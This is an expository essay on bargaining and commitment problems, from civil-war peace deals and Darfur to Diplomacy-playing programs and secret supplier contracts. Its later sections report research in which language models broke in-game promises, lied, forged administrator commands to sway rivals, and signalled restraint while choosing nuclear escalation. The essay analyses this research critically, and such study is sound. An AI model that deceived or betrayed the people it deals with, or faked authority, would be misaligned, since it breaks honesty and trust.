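Cunningham's remaining mechanism is that each group wants to sign last, when only its consent is still needed for peace. How much a group gains by signing last depends on what the earlier signers have already received.

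Suppose peace is worth 1 to a government, and worth nothing to two rebel groups beyond what the government concedes. The government needs both signatures. It negotiates with one group at a time, and they split the gain equally. If the government delivers its concessions as soon as a group signs and can't take them back, peace is still worth 1 to the government when it negotiates with the second group, so that group gets 1/2. The government expects this, so it has only 1/2 to share with the first group, which gets 1/4. With four groups, the last would get 1/2 and the first only 1/16. Every group would rather wait, and if they all do, the war continues.

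Now suppose the government delivers its concessions only after both groups have signed. Any concession it promises the first group leaves less for the second to bargain over, and each of the three parties gets 1/3.

Waiting can also backfire if the government doesn't need every group to sign. A partial deal frees part of the government's army, and the first signer may join the government against the group that waited. DeRouen and Olson Lounsbery (2023) point out that a government facing several factions may make a deal with one of them, then either negotiate with the others or use more targeted force.

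### What the records of civil wars show

Cunningham tested his theory with monthly data on all the parties to civil wars since the Second World War, and found a strong correlation between the number of veto players and how long a war lasted. *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration of peace* (Cunningham, 2012) reports that a civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two. The average lengths may differ by less than that. For example, if the yearly chance of a war ending were 20% with two veto players and about 11% with four, the war with four would be four times as likely to last thirteen years, but its average length would be about nine years instead of five.

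Long wars may also produce more groups. Suppose every war had the same 10% chance of ending each year, and the rebels split once every five years. Wars that ended in their third year would have two parties and wars that ended in their sixteenth would have five, even though the number of parties had no effect on how long wars lasted. Monthly data help because they allow comparisons between wars of the same age with different numbers of parties. But another factor might cause both the splits and the delay. Fearon finds in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?* that wars last longer when rebels get much of their money from contraband such as opium or diamonds. The same money could help a splinter group survive on its own.

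Later studies broadly support Cunningham, but they make the role of strength less clear. *Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham 2010) finds that outside states that intervene with their own agenda make wars substantially longer, and that their effect is much larger than that of intervention in general. *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham 2013) finds that civil war is much more likely to begin when a self-determination movement is divided. David Cunningham's book also gives some support to the idea that stronger veto players prolong wars. Yet *It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan 2009) argues that rebels strong enough to threaten the government tend to fight short wars and win concessions, while wars last longer when rebels can survive in remote areas but are too weak to extract concessions. These findings are compatible if a group needs much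 more strength to force a deal than to block peace.

### Promising to disarm

Armed groups that agree on terms still have to survive while they carry them out. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990 and found that only 20% ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. The parties held formal talks in 17 of the 41 wars, and almost all of these produced at least a draft ceasefire. Walter concludes that the main obstacle to settlement is a lack of trust that the other side will keep the terms.

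States that make peace with each other can keep their armies and go back to fighting if one of them cheats, but the parties to a civil war have to merge or disband their forces. An inspector can count the weapons that rebels hand in, but not the ones they have hidden, and cannot check what the government will do once the rebels are defenceless. Disarming in stages only delays the point at which they become defenceless.

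Even a small risk of attack can keep rebels from disarming. Suppose fighting on is worth 0.4 to them, peace is worth 0.5, and an attack after they have disarmed is worth −5. They will disarm only if the chance of an attack is below about 1.8%, so they would reject a plan with a 5% chance of one.

Walter's solution is an outside guarantor that has an interest in keeping the peace, has enough force to punish a breach, and shows its resolve visibly, for example by stationing troops. In Zimbabwe in 1979, the rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government was in place.

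All six wars with an outside guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. Most of the 35 never reached formal talks, so a fairer comparison counts only the wars that did. If all eight settlements came from formal talks, that comparison is six out of six against two out of eleven, still a large difference. In the two wars settled without a guarantee, Colombia and Yemen, the parties had no organised armies of their own to disband.

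But the result is partly built into the data, because Walter counted massive outside ground forces as a guarantee only if they brought peace, so no guarantee of that kind could fail. Outside states may also prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to last. Some of the guarantees were also weak. The one in Sudan in 1972 was little more than the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise. The agreement there also included detailed arrangements for a southern government and a shared army, which may have done much to keep the peace. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, claims more cautiously that UN peacekeeping seems to help stabilise peace when it supports a negotiated settlement.

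### Attacks that make a sincere promise look false

A faction that opposes the talks can also damage trust between the parties that support them. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, model extremists who exploit the moderates' uncertainty about each other. After an attack, a government may not know whether the rebel leader in the talks tried to prevent it.

Suppose the government thinks there is a 70% chance that a rebel leader is sincere about peace. If he has firm control over his side, an attack happens 10% of the time when he is sincere and 60% of the time when he isn't. One attack then reduces the government's confidence in him from 70% to 28%. If his control is weak, and attacks happen 50% of the time even when he is sincere, its confidence falls only to 66%. This is consistent with Kydd and Walter's finding that extremists are most likely to succeed when the other side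 believes the moderates are strong.

A leader could protect his reputation by admitting that he can't control every faction. But the government would then have less reason to make concessions for his signature, because he couldn't deliver a ceasefire.

### Abuja, 2006

Rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, took up arms in 2003 over the region's political and economic marginalisation. The government fought them with its own forces and an Arab militia, the Janjaweed. The seventh round of peace talks began in Abuja, Nigeria, in November 2005, with the African Union (AU) as mediator. *No Ownership, No Peace* (Nathan, 2006) is an account of the talks by a member of the mediation team, who served until mid-March 2006, before the final text appeared.

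| Party | Position during the talks | Decision on 5 May 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Government of Sudan | Under no great military threat from the rebels | Signed |
| Minni Minawi's faction of the Sudan Liberation Movement (SLM) | Largest rebel force, with fighters mainly from a group that makes up about 8% of Darfur's people | Signed |
| Abdel Wahid al Nur's SLM faction | Weaker militarily, with support mainly from Darfur's largest ethnic group | Refused |
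| Justice and Equality Movement (JEM) | Small force with aims for the whole of Sudan | Refused |

The talks' international sponsors set a series of deadlines, starting with 31 December 2005. The early ones passed without consequences, so the parties ignored them. The final deadline, 30 April, was effectively an unverifiable commitment because nobody could tell beforehand whether the sponsors would enforce it.

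Five days before the deadline, the mediators presented an 86-page text in English and told the parties to take it or leave it. The Arabic version was ready only on 28 April. The rebels asked for three weeks to study the text, and rejected it when the mediators refused. The mediators then extended the deadline twice, by 48 hours each time. American, British and Nigerian leaders offered the rebels guarantees and amendments, and threatened them with sanctions. Minawi gave in at the last minute. He asked for more time to bring in the other groups, but the sponsors would not wait.

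After the ceremony, the AU gave the others until 15 May to sign, and later extended the deadline to the end of May and then to early July. Abdel Wahid wanted more compensation for victims, stronger political representation, and a role for the SLM in monitoring the Janjaweed's disarmament and protecting people who returned home. The sponsors refused to renegotiate a text that the government and Minawi had already approved. He could still sign, but withholding his signature no longer gave him any bargaining power. The process ended in early June, when he missed a meeting he had agreed to attend.

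The request about monitoring mattered because the government had repeatedly promised to disarm the Janjaweed and had not done so. An AU officer quoted by the International Crisis Group said that disarmament would not happen without UN verification. Chad's president, Idriss Déby, said that the holdouts would sign if the UN guaranteed security. But Déby had his own interests, since he was backing some of the most militant rebels, according to Logos' *Is It Too Late For Darfur?*. A Pulitzer Center article reports that Sudan's government had assured the American negotiator that it would admit UN peacekeepers after an agreement. The rebels would therefore have had to sign before they knew whether the peacekeepers would arrive.

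The government and Minawi repeatedly broke the security terms they had signed. They also formed an alliance and attacked communities that supported Abdel Wahid, while the Janjaweed continued its own attacks. By mid-September, the government had launched a major offensive to crush the rebellion.

### Why the agreement failed

Holding out for better terms partly explains the rebels' refusals. Their first refusal won them amendments, and after so many missed deadlines Abdel Wahid had some reason to expect another chance to bargain. But if he had been exploiting the value of the last signature, he would probably have asked for more once Minawi had signed. Nathan says that Abdel Wahid's formal demands stayed the same throughout, and that he was the only leader who keenly wanted a settlement. JEM's refusal fits a shrinking bargaining range better, because no agreement about Darfur alone could satisfy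 its national aims.

Nathan puts much of the blame on the deadlines, which left the mediators no time to build trust and produced a text the parties had not negotiated themselves. More time might have helped Abdel Wahid, but it is less clear that it would have changed the other parties, since Nathan also says most of them saw the battlefield as the place to advance their interests.

Abdel Wahid's signature would probably not have made the agreement hold, because both parties that did sign broke it. International Crisis Group's *Darfur's Fragile Peace Agreement* warned in June 2006 that the agreement depended heavily on the goodwill of the parties, including a government that had broken many earlier commitments. A commentary in the Sudan Tribune claims that the political differences were small and that Abdel Wahid's signature would have prevented the later crisis. His signature might have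 removed the reason for the alliance against his supporters.

The holdouts also had to consider the 2005 agreement that ended a separate war between the government and rebels in southern Sudan. According to Logos, the main reason for the SLM and JEM to sign their own agreement was to gain a part in the national changes promised in the 2005 deal, and those changes were falling far behind schedule. Lack of enforcement therefore explains more of the failure than competition to sign last, although a reliable guarantee would not have met JEM's national demands.

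Darfur also shows how a failed agreement can increase the number of groups. Several leaders left Abdel Wahid's faction because he would not sign, and some of Minawi's commanders suspended the agreement he had signed. JEM and leaders from different factions formed a new alliance to counter the fragmentation, but in July a group of Abdel Wahid's commanders announced that they had overthrown him.

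## Diplomacy and other games of talk followed by simultaneous moves

The rebel leaders in Darfur dealt with several parties at once, changed allies, and could not check one another's promises. Players of the board game Diplomacy face the same problems, under rules a computer can follow.

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for supply centres, the provinces that determine how many units each player can keep. The first to control 18 centres wins. In the full game, as *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) describes it, players can exchange private messages before each set of orders. Nothing they say is binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. According to *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), an article from the media company Every, each unit has a strength of 1,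 each supporting unit adds 1, and the stronger side wins the conflict, with no luck involved.

Suppose Ann attacks a province that Carol's army occupies. If Ann attacks alone, her strength of 1 only equals Carol's, and Carol's army stays where it is. If Bob supports the attack, Ann has strength 2 and takes the province. Bob can promise his support, but Ann has to send in her army before she finds out whether he meant it.

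### Ten million futures in one turn

If each player considers only ten sensible sets of orders, seven players have ten million (10^7) possible joint moves in one turn and 10^14 over two turns. A program that checks a million combinations a second would need ten seconds to search one turn ahead, about three years for two turns, and over thirty million years for three. With only two players, it could search three turns ahead in one second.

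Ten options each is also a drastic simplification. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of legal actions per turn in Diplomacy between 10^21 and 10^64, compared with fewer than 100 in chess.

A faster computer would solve only part of the problem, because searching deeper also requires better predictions of the other players. A chess program can assume that its opponent will choose the reply that hurts it most, since one side's gain is the other's loss. If the opponent plays worse than that, the program does even better. In Diplomacy, a move that hurts Ann may help Bob and ruin Carol, so Ann has to work out what the other six players want, what they believe, and what they have promised one another. If she predicts each rival's orders correctly 80% of the time, and her errors are independent, she gets all six right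 in 26% of turns and in two consecutive turns only 7% of the time.

### Selfish rivals or a united front

Programs for games with many players usually rely on a simple assumption about the other players. In the 1980s Luckhart and Irani introduced max^n, which assumes that each player maximises their own score. Paranoid search assumes that all the others have united against the program. Both methods work backward from the furthest positions the program considers.

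The two can recommend different moves. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol share ten centres. Ann can either advance, and then Bob replies, or hold, and then Carol replies.

| Ann's move | Reply | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | Bob leaves her alone | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Advance | Bob attacks her | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Hold | Carol leaves her alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Hold | Carol attacks her | 3 | 3 | 4 |

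With max^n, Ann expects Bob not to attack her, because he prefers 3 centres to 2. Advancing is then worth 6 to her. Holding is worth 3, because Carol gains by attacking, so Ann advances. With paranoid search, she expects Bob to attack even though he would lose a centre, so advancing is worth only 1, and she holds.

Talk can change which forecast is right. Carol would gain six centres if Bob attacked, so she might promise him two of them, which would leave him with four. But the promise isn't binding, and once Bob has attacked, Carol does better by keeping all seven. Max^n predicts Bob's reply correctly if he foresees this, and paranoid search does if he trusts Carol, although he would be attacking only to help himself. Ann should advance if she thinks the chance of an attack is below 60%, but neither method can estimate that chance.

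Paranoid search reduces the game to two sides, so a program can use alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect its choice. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that this shortcut doesn't work for max^n. A cruder shortcut is to consider only a few promising options for each player. With three options instead of ten, two turns of a seven-player game have 4.8 million combinations instead of 10^14, but the program may discard the best move. Neither assumption about the other players is better in every game. Research summarised in *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022) found that paranoid search did better in four-player chess, and a version of max^n did better in three-player Chinese checkers. In both games, players take turns and see each other's moves, which makes prediction easier than in Diplomacy.

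### When seeing further hurts

A search that stops before the end of the game needs an estimate of the value of each position where it stops. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that if these values are exactly right, a short search can find the best strategy for the current position. This is why Ann could solve Rubinstein's bargaining game by looking one step ahead, once she knew her continuation value. In Diplomacy, a position may have no single correct value, because its value depends on who allies with whom afterwards, and several patterns of alliance may be in equilibrium.

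Turrini (2015), in *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight*, quotes Rubinstein's view that modelling players who can foresee only part of a game "remains a great challenge". *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) pairs a fully rational player with one who looks a fixed number of moves ahead and judges the positions there by a rule of thumb.

A small example shows how such a player can gain or lose. Ann and Bob share a border for five turns, and each turn they simultaneously choose peace or attack. If both choose peace, each gets 3 points. If both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player who sees one turn ahead always attacks. A player who sees two turns ahead, and assumes that peace will continue unless somebody breaks it, keeps the peace until the last turn, because attacking seems to be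 worth 4 + 1 = 5 over two turns and peace 3 + 3 = 6. Two players who both see the whole game, and know this about each other, reason backward from the last turn and attack from the start.

| How far they see | Ann's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both see one turn | 5 | 5 |
| Both see two turns | 13 | 13 |
| Ann sees all five, Bob sees two | 14 | 10 |
| Both see all five | 5 | 5 |

If only Ann sees the whole game, she attacks in the fourth turn, just before Bob would attack. Seeing further than Bob helps her, but if both see the whole game, each loses 8 points because they can see the last turn. Ordinary Diplomacy has no fixed last turn, although experimenters usually set one to limit costs.

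### Cicero

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that played the full game of Diplomacy with people. It avoided most of the 10^14 combinations by considering only orders that people might plausibly give.

Cicero read the board and the messages, then sampled a small set of likely orders for each player. It simulated the coming turn many times, shifting each player's choices toward whatever did best against the others' choices. It kept these choices close to how people usually play, because a plan that works against perfect players may fail against people. To judge what would happen after that turn, it used a learned estimate of each player's prospects. The resulting plan included Cicero's own orders and the orders it aimed to get from another player, and a language model wrote messages to fit that plan. Replies could change Cicero's predictions and lead it to plan again. Cicero could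 therefore send a sincere message that became false because it changed its plan before the players revealed their orders.

Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero averaged more than double the score of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, as Bakhtin and colleagues reported in *Science*. It may have won mostly through better strategy rather than dialogue, according to an analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025).

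Players can also communicate through their moves. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy in which players may not talk. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls it moving into an Austrian home centre early on. Human players would often have read that move as an act of war. A program that ignores such conventions may find stronger moves, but other players may misread its intentions.

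### Agreements that last one turn

Kramár and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, studied promises without the complications of ordinary language. They took programs that already played Diplomacy well without talking and let pairs of them agree on what to do in the next turn.

They compared two protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, the only possible deal is a one-turn peace, which takes effect if both players propose it. Under Propose-Choose, each player can offer every other player a complete set of orders for the two of them. Each player then picks one of the offers they have made or received, and a deal takes effect if both players pick it. Bob can pick only one deal, so if Ann wants a deal with him, she has to make an offer that he prefers to everybody else's.

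The programs simulated the next turn under a sample of possible deals and estimated each side's chance of winning. They scored each deal by multiplying the two sides' gains over having no deal, as in Nash's bargaining solution. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a 14% chance of winning without a deal. A deal that raises Ann to 20% and Bob to 15% scores 6 × 1 = 6. A deal that raises both to 17% scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the programs would prefer it.

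When deals were binding, players who could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under the Propose-Choose protocol and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal, with 10,000 games per comparison. A binding deal also makes prediction easier because it leaves fewer possible moves. If each of the seven players has ten options and a deal completely fixes Ann's and Bob's orders, the number of possible joint moves falls from 10^7 to 10^5.

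The researchers then let some players break their agreements. A Simple Deviator forgot every deal it had made. A Conditional Deviator assumed its partner would keep the deal and looked for the best orders against that partner, and those orders often broke the agreement. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as players who always kept their word.

Two kinds of defender responded to the first broken deal by changing how they treated the offender for the rest of the game. Binary Negotiators refused to make any more deals with it. Sanctioning Agents tried to maximise their own chance of winning minus the offender's. They would choose a 14% chance that left the offender with 10% over a 16% chance that left the offender with 20%. Refusing to deal reduced the deviators' advantage, but sanctions worked better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, a Conditional Deviator won much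 less often than they did.

Finally, the researchers tuned one deviator to decide when to break deals with six Sanctioning Agents. It did so only when the immediate gain was large and the others were too weak to retaliate much. This Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its agreements under Mutual Proposal and won 1.7% more often than each of the others, or about 14.5% of games compared with 14.2%. In the games where it broke a deal, it waited until turn 82 of 101 on average. It won 53% of those games, but it broke deals when it was already in a strong position, so this figure doesn't measure how much breaking them helped.

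Sanctions could work because every order becomes public at the end of the turn, so everybody learns whether Bob kept a promise they couldn't verify when he made it. In Wolitzky's model, where only one side sees a noisy reading of what the other took, punishment is much harder to sustain. The agents were also built to impose sanctions. Punishing leaves the punisher somewhat worse off, so agents that kept learning might stop doing it, and Kramár and colleagues found that their population was only close to an equilibrium.

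### Language models at the board

General language models have only recently become able to play Diplomacy. In a simplified single-player test in *SPIN-Bench* (2025), just three of the models, o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o, could finish. Later that year, Duffy and colleagues gave models a more helpful text description of the board, and even fairly small models completed whole games without special training.

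In Duffy and colleagues' main comparison, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, 0.65 points ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. In games without messages, its lead over Kimi-K2 was 3.1 points. The researchers suspect that in games with messages, o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory.

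Broken promises were measured in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from the messages, and another checked them against the orders that immediately followed.

| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
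| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Average rates ranged from 35% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. But a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while to keep a promise of support, it must write exactly the right order. In the main comparison, the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, so some of these betrayals were probably mistakes. The judging was also imprecise. In a check on 50 messages, different runs of GPT-4o agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

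In June 2025, Every announced that the most successful models learned to lie and betray. The later data don't clearly support this. Kimi-K2 broke many more promises than Gemini-2.5-Flash, but their scores of 40.6 and 39.5 are well within each other's margins of error.

False messages did sometimes work in a separate test, where one player had to win over rivals who all regarded it as an enemy. Lies improved a rival's attitude in 11% of attempts, and forged commands from an administrator did so in 31%. The rivals were all copies of Mistral-Small, so other models may be harder to fool.

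Prompts also had a large effect on play. Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three, when its prompts demanded attacks and strongly discouraged holding still.

Researchers have since had stronger models play all seven sides. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on a map of ancient China. If nobody has captured 14 of the 27 centres after 20 rounds, whoever holds the most wins. Every player can therefore tell in advance when the last round will be, as Ann and Bob could on their border.

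### A nuclear crisis with two players

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each of the three models played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each side then announced a move, called a signal, and secretly chose its actual move from 30 options that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The actual move could differ from the signal.

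Payne describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn, but in his detailed design each side sees the other's signal only in the next turn. Under that design, an announcement could build or damage a reputation, but it could not affect the rival's choice in that turn. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), another two-player study, each side reads a short message from the other before choosing, as players do in Diplomacy.

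| | Moves that matched the signal | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude's average combines different behavior at different levels of conflict. At low levels, its moves matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of its moves were more aggressive than it had announced, and at high levels 60% were. Random accidents in the game also made some moves more aggressive than intended, but they affected at most 15% of nuclear-level moves, too few to explain the gap between Claude's signals and its moves. Claude's opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it.

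At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats rarely worked, and after a nuclear-level move the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. But the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game.

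Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened, and did not account for how the last turn would change GPT-5.2's choice. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

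League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a similar two-sided game with a different result. Their AI players avoided war over a disputed border, and did so again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They suggest that escalation depends on the objectives set in a game rather than on the models' dispositions. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their moves freely while Payne's chose from a menu, so they don't claim to know which difference mattered.

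Payne's results suggest that the model matters too. In the same scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear attack within 16 turns. The effect of Duffy and colleagues' prompts supports League and Dawson's view that instructions matter a great deal, so the model and the instructions probably both contribute.

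These games provide little evidence of how often real crises would turn nuclear. A model that breaks its word in Payne's game loses credibility with one opponent, but it has no public to impose audience costs and no population to lose. With only two players, it also has no ally to reassure, and no third state can deter an attack or spoil a settlement, as one could in Gallop's model. Payne lists crises with more parties as future work.

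Comparisons within a game are more useful, because researchers can change one rule and keep the rest. Welfare Diplomacy, a version of Diplomacy that Mukobi and colleagues proposed in 2023, could help separate the effect of the game's objective from the models' own dispositions. Players earn points every winter for each supply centre they hold beyond the number of units they keep, so they gain by disarming and there need not be a single winner. If the same models broke far fewer promises under those rules, the objective would explain much of their behaviour in the ordinary game.

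## One agent with several principals who cannot see each other's terms

In some bargains, parties with different aims depend on the same agent, unlike in Diplomacy, where each player gives orders only to its own units. A broker may sell goods for several manufacturers, or an official may receive offers from several companies that want different decisions. Economists call this common agency. Each principal can influence the agent but has to guess what the others have offered.

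### Competing offers to a common agent

*Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) treats common agency as an auction. The principals simultaneously name a payment for each action the agent could take, so none of them sees the others' offers before making its own. The agent then takes the action with the largest total payment. Offers are binding, and each principal pays what it offered for that action. The principals know what every action is worth to each of them.

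Suppose Ann and Bob are the principals, and the agent can choose A, B or C at no cost to itself. The table gives the value of each option and the offers in two equilibria.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Value to Bob | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Ann's offers when the agent picks C | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob's offers when the agent picks C | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Ann's offers when the agent picks A | 7 | 0 | 0 |
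| Bob's offers when the agent picks A | 0 | 7 | 0 |

C is worth 14 in total, more than A or B. When Ann offers 3 for A and 1 for C, and Bob offers 3 for B and 2 for C, every option pays the agent 3. Bernheim and Whinston show that in equilibrium the agent breaks such ties in favour of the option with the highest total value, so it picks C. Ann keeps 7 and Bob keeps 4. If Ann offered less for C, the agent would pick another option, and even getting A would leave her with only the same 7. Bob can't gain by offering less for C either, because getting B would also leave him with 4.

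But the principals can also end up with A. If Ann offers 7 for A and nothing else, and Bob offers 7 for B and nothing else, the agent picks A and earns 7. Ann keeps 3, Bob gets nothing, and the total value falls from 14 to 10. Neither can fix this alone, because the other offers nothing for C and either would have to pay the whole 7 for it. That would leave Ann with only 1, and Bob values C at 6.

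Bernheim and Whinston rule out this outcome by assuming that offers are "truthful" in a technical sense. A truthful offer rises and falls with the principal's own values, except that no payment can be negative. Ann values A at 2 more than C, so she offers 2 more for it and keeps the same amount whichever of the two the agent picks. If A wins and Ann keeps 3, truthfulness requires her to offer 5 for C as well. Bob keeps nothing, so he would have to offer 6 for C. Their offers for C would total 11, and the agent would pick C.

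There are two arguments for expecting truthful offers. The first is that at least one of a principal's best replies is always truthful, whatever the other principals do, so a principal loses nothing by making such an offer. This argument is fairly weak, because in the inefficient equilibrium Ann does just as well by ignoring C. The better argument is that principals who can talk would not stay in that equilibrium. Ann and Bob could agree to switch to the offers that give them 7 and 4, and neither would then gain by breaking the agreement. Bernheim and Whinston prove that only truthful outcomes remain stable when principals can make such agreements, even if the agreements are not binding. The agent has a good reason to keep the principals from talking, because it earns 7 if they ignore C and only 3 if they coordinate.

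The agent also gains when its principals disagree more strongly. If A were worth 12 to Ann instead of 10, truthful offers would still lead to C, and Ann would keep 7 as before. Bob would keep 2 instead of 4, because he would have to outbid her stronger interest in A, and the agent would earn 5. If Ann and Bob each wanted as much as possible of a fixed pie, the agent would end up with its entire value. No proposer in Baron and Ferejohn's committee does as well, since each has to give other members a share to win their votes.

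With two principals, truthful offers lead to a single division, but with three there can be several. In one of Bernheim and Whinston's examples, three principals share an action worth 30 in total. The agent earns 12 and one principal keeps 1. The other two can split the remaining 17 in any way that gives neither more than 10. A principal can easily predict the agent's choice and still not know which of these divisions the others expect.

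### One supplier and many secret contracts

Secret terms cause a different problem in the reverse of common agency, where one party makes promises to many. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole analysed this in 1990 for a supplier that sells to competing firms. In *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* (McAfee and Schwartz, 1994), each firm fears that the supplier will privately give a rival better terms, and the supplier would be better off if it could publicly commit to all its contracts at the outset.

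Suppose a supplier has no costs and sells its product through n competing shops. If the shops sell a total quantity Q, the price is 1 − Q. Joint profit is then Q(1 − Q), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at Q = 1/2. With public contracts, the supplier can sell each shop 1/(2n) units for a fee equal to the shop's revenue, and collect the whole 1/4.

Now suppose the contracts are secret and there are two shops, run by Ann and Bob. The supplier offers Ann 1/4 of a unit for a fee of 1/8 and promises to sell Bob no more than that. If it keeps the promise, the price is 1/2 and Ann breaks even. But the supplier could sell Bob 3/8 instead. The price would fall to 3/8, and Bob's revenue would rise from 0.125 to 0.141, a gain he and the supplier could share. Ann's revenue would fall to 0.094, less than the fee she had paid. She can work this out without seeing Bob's contract, so she refuses to pay 1/8.

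The temptation disappears only when each shop buys 1/3 of a unit. If Ann has 1/3, the quantity that earns the most from Bob's shop is also 1/3. With n shops, each buys 1/(n + 1), and joint profit is n/(n + 1)². These results assume that a shop that receives an unexpected offer believes the others' terms are unchanged.

| Shops | Joint profit, public terms | Joint profit, secret terms | Planned revenue per shop, public terms | Revenue of one shop secretly favoured |
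|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.076 |

The supplier's promise becomes harder to believe as the number of shops grows, because a larger share of the harm from a secret favour to one shop falls on the others. With ten shops, the favour would triple that shop's revenue. The supplier loses most from the secrecy, since it would have collected the profit. Customers benefit because the price falls from 0.50 to 0.33 with two shops and to 0.09 with ten.

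The result depends on what a shop concludes from an unexpected offer. Suppose Ann believes that the supplier always offers every shop the same terms. If it offers her 1/3 of a unit, she assumes it has offered Bob 1/3 too, so she will pay less per unit. The supplier then has no reason to exceed the original plan, and joint profit returns to 1/4. But this belief is hard to justify when the supplier negotiates with each shop separately, because its offer to Ann doesn't limit what it can sell to Bob.

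A more suspicious Ann might ask which deal with Bob would be most profitable for the supplier, given what it has sold her. If quantities are fixed and fees are paid in advance, the supplier still ends up with the low profit. Bob can't see Ann's contract, so what he will pay depends on how much he thinks she has bought. Selling her less therefore doesn't make it more profitable to sell him less. The follower in Bagwell's example also responded to the move he expected rather than the leader's actual move.

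McAfee and Schwartz find that a clause entitling Ann to any better terms Bob gets generally doesn't solve the problem. In the example, Bob has 3/8 of a unit for a fee of 0.141. If Ann took the same contract, the price would fall to 1/4 and she would lose 0.047, compared with 0.031 if she kept her own. The supplier can therefore favour Bob without breaking the clause or giving Ann a reason to use it.

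The wording of a most-favored-customer clause matters. In *Most‐Favored‐Customer Clauses and Multilateral Contracting*, DeGraba (1996) points out that McAfee and Schwartz's finding concerns clauses that let a firm swap its whole contract for another firm's. DeGraba and Andrew Postlewaite had shown that similar protection for customers can solve a related problem for the seller of a durable input. The supplier can also avoid the problem by dealing with only one firm, but that firm has to believe the supplier will never sign up another.

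### A shared agent that settles bets

Ann and Bob could avoid guessing each other's terms if they agreed in advance on how a shared agent should act. A family might share a household robot this way, or several countries might share a security system. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked how much weight such an agent should give each principal over time.

The principals want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would give one of them more without giving another less. John Harsanyi proved that, if the principals hold the same beliefs, an agent with such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, and the weights never change. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights can be worse for everyone if the principals hold different beliefs.

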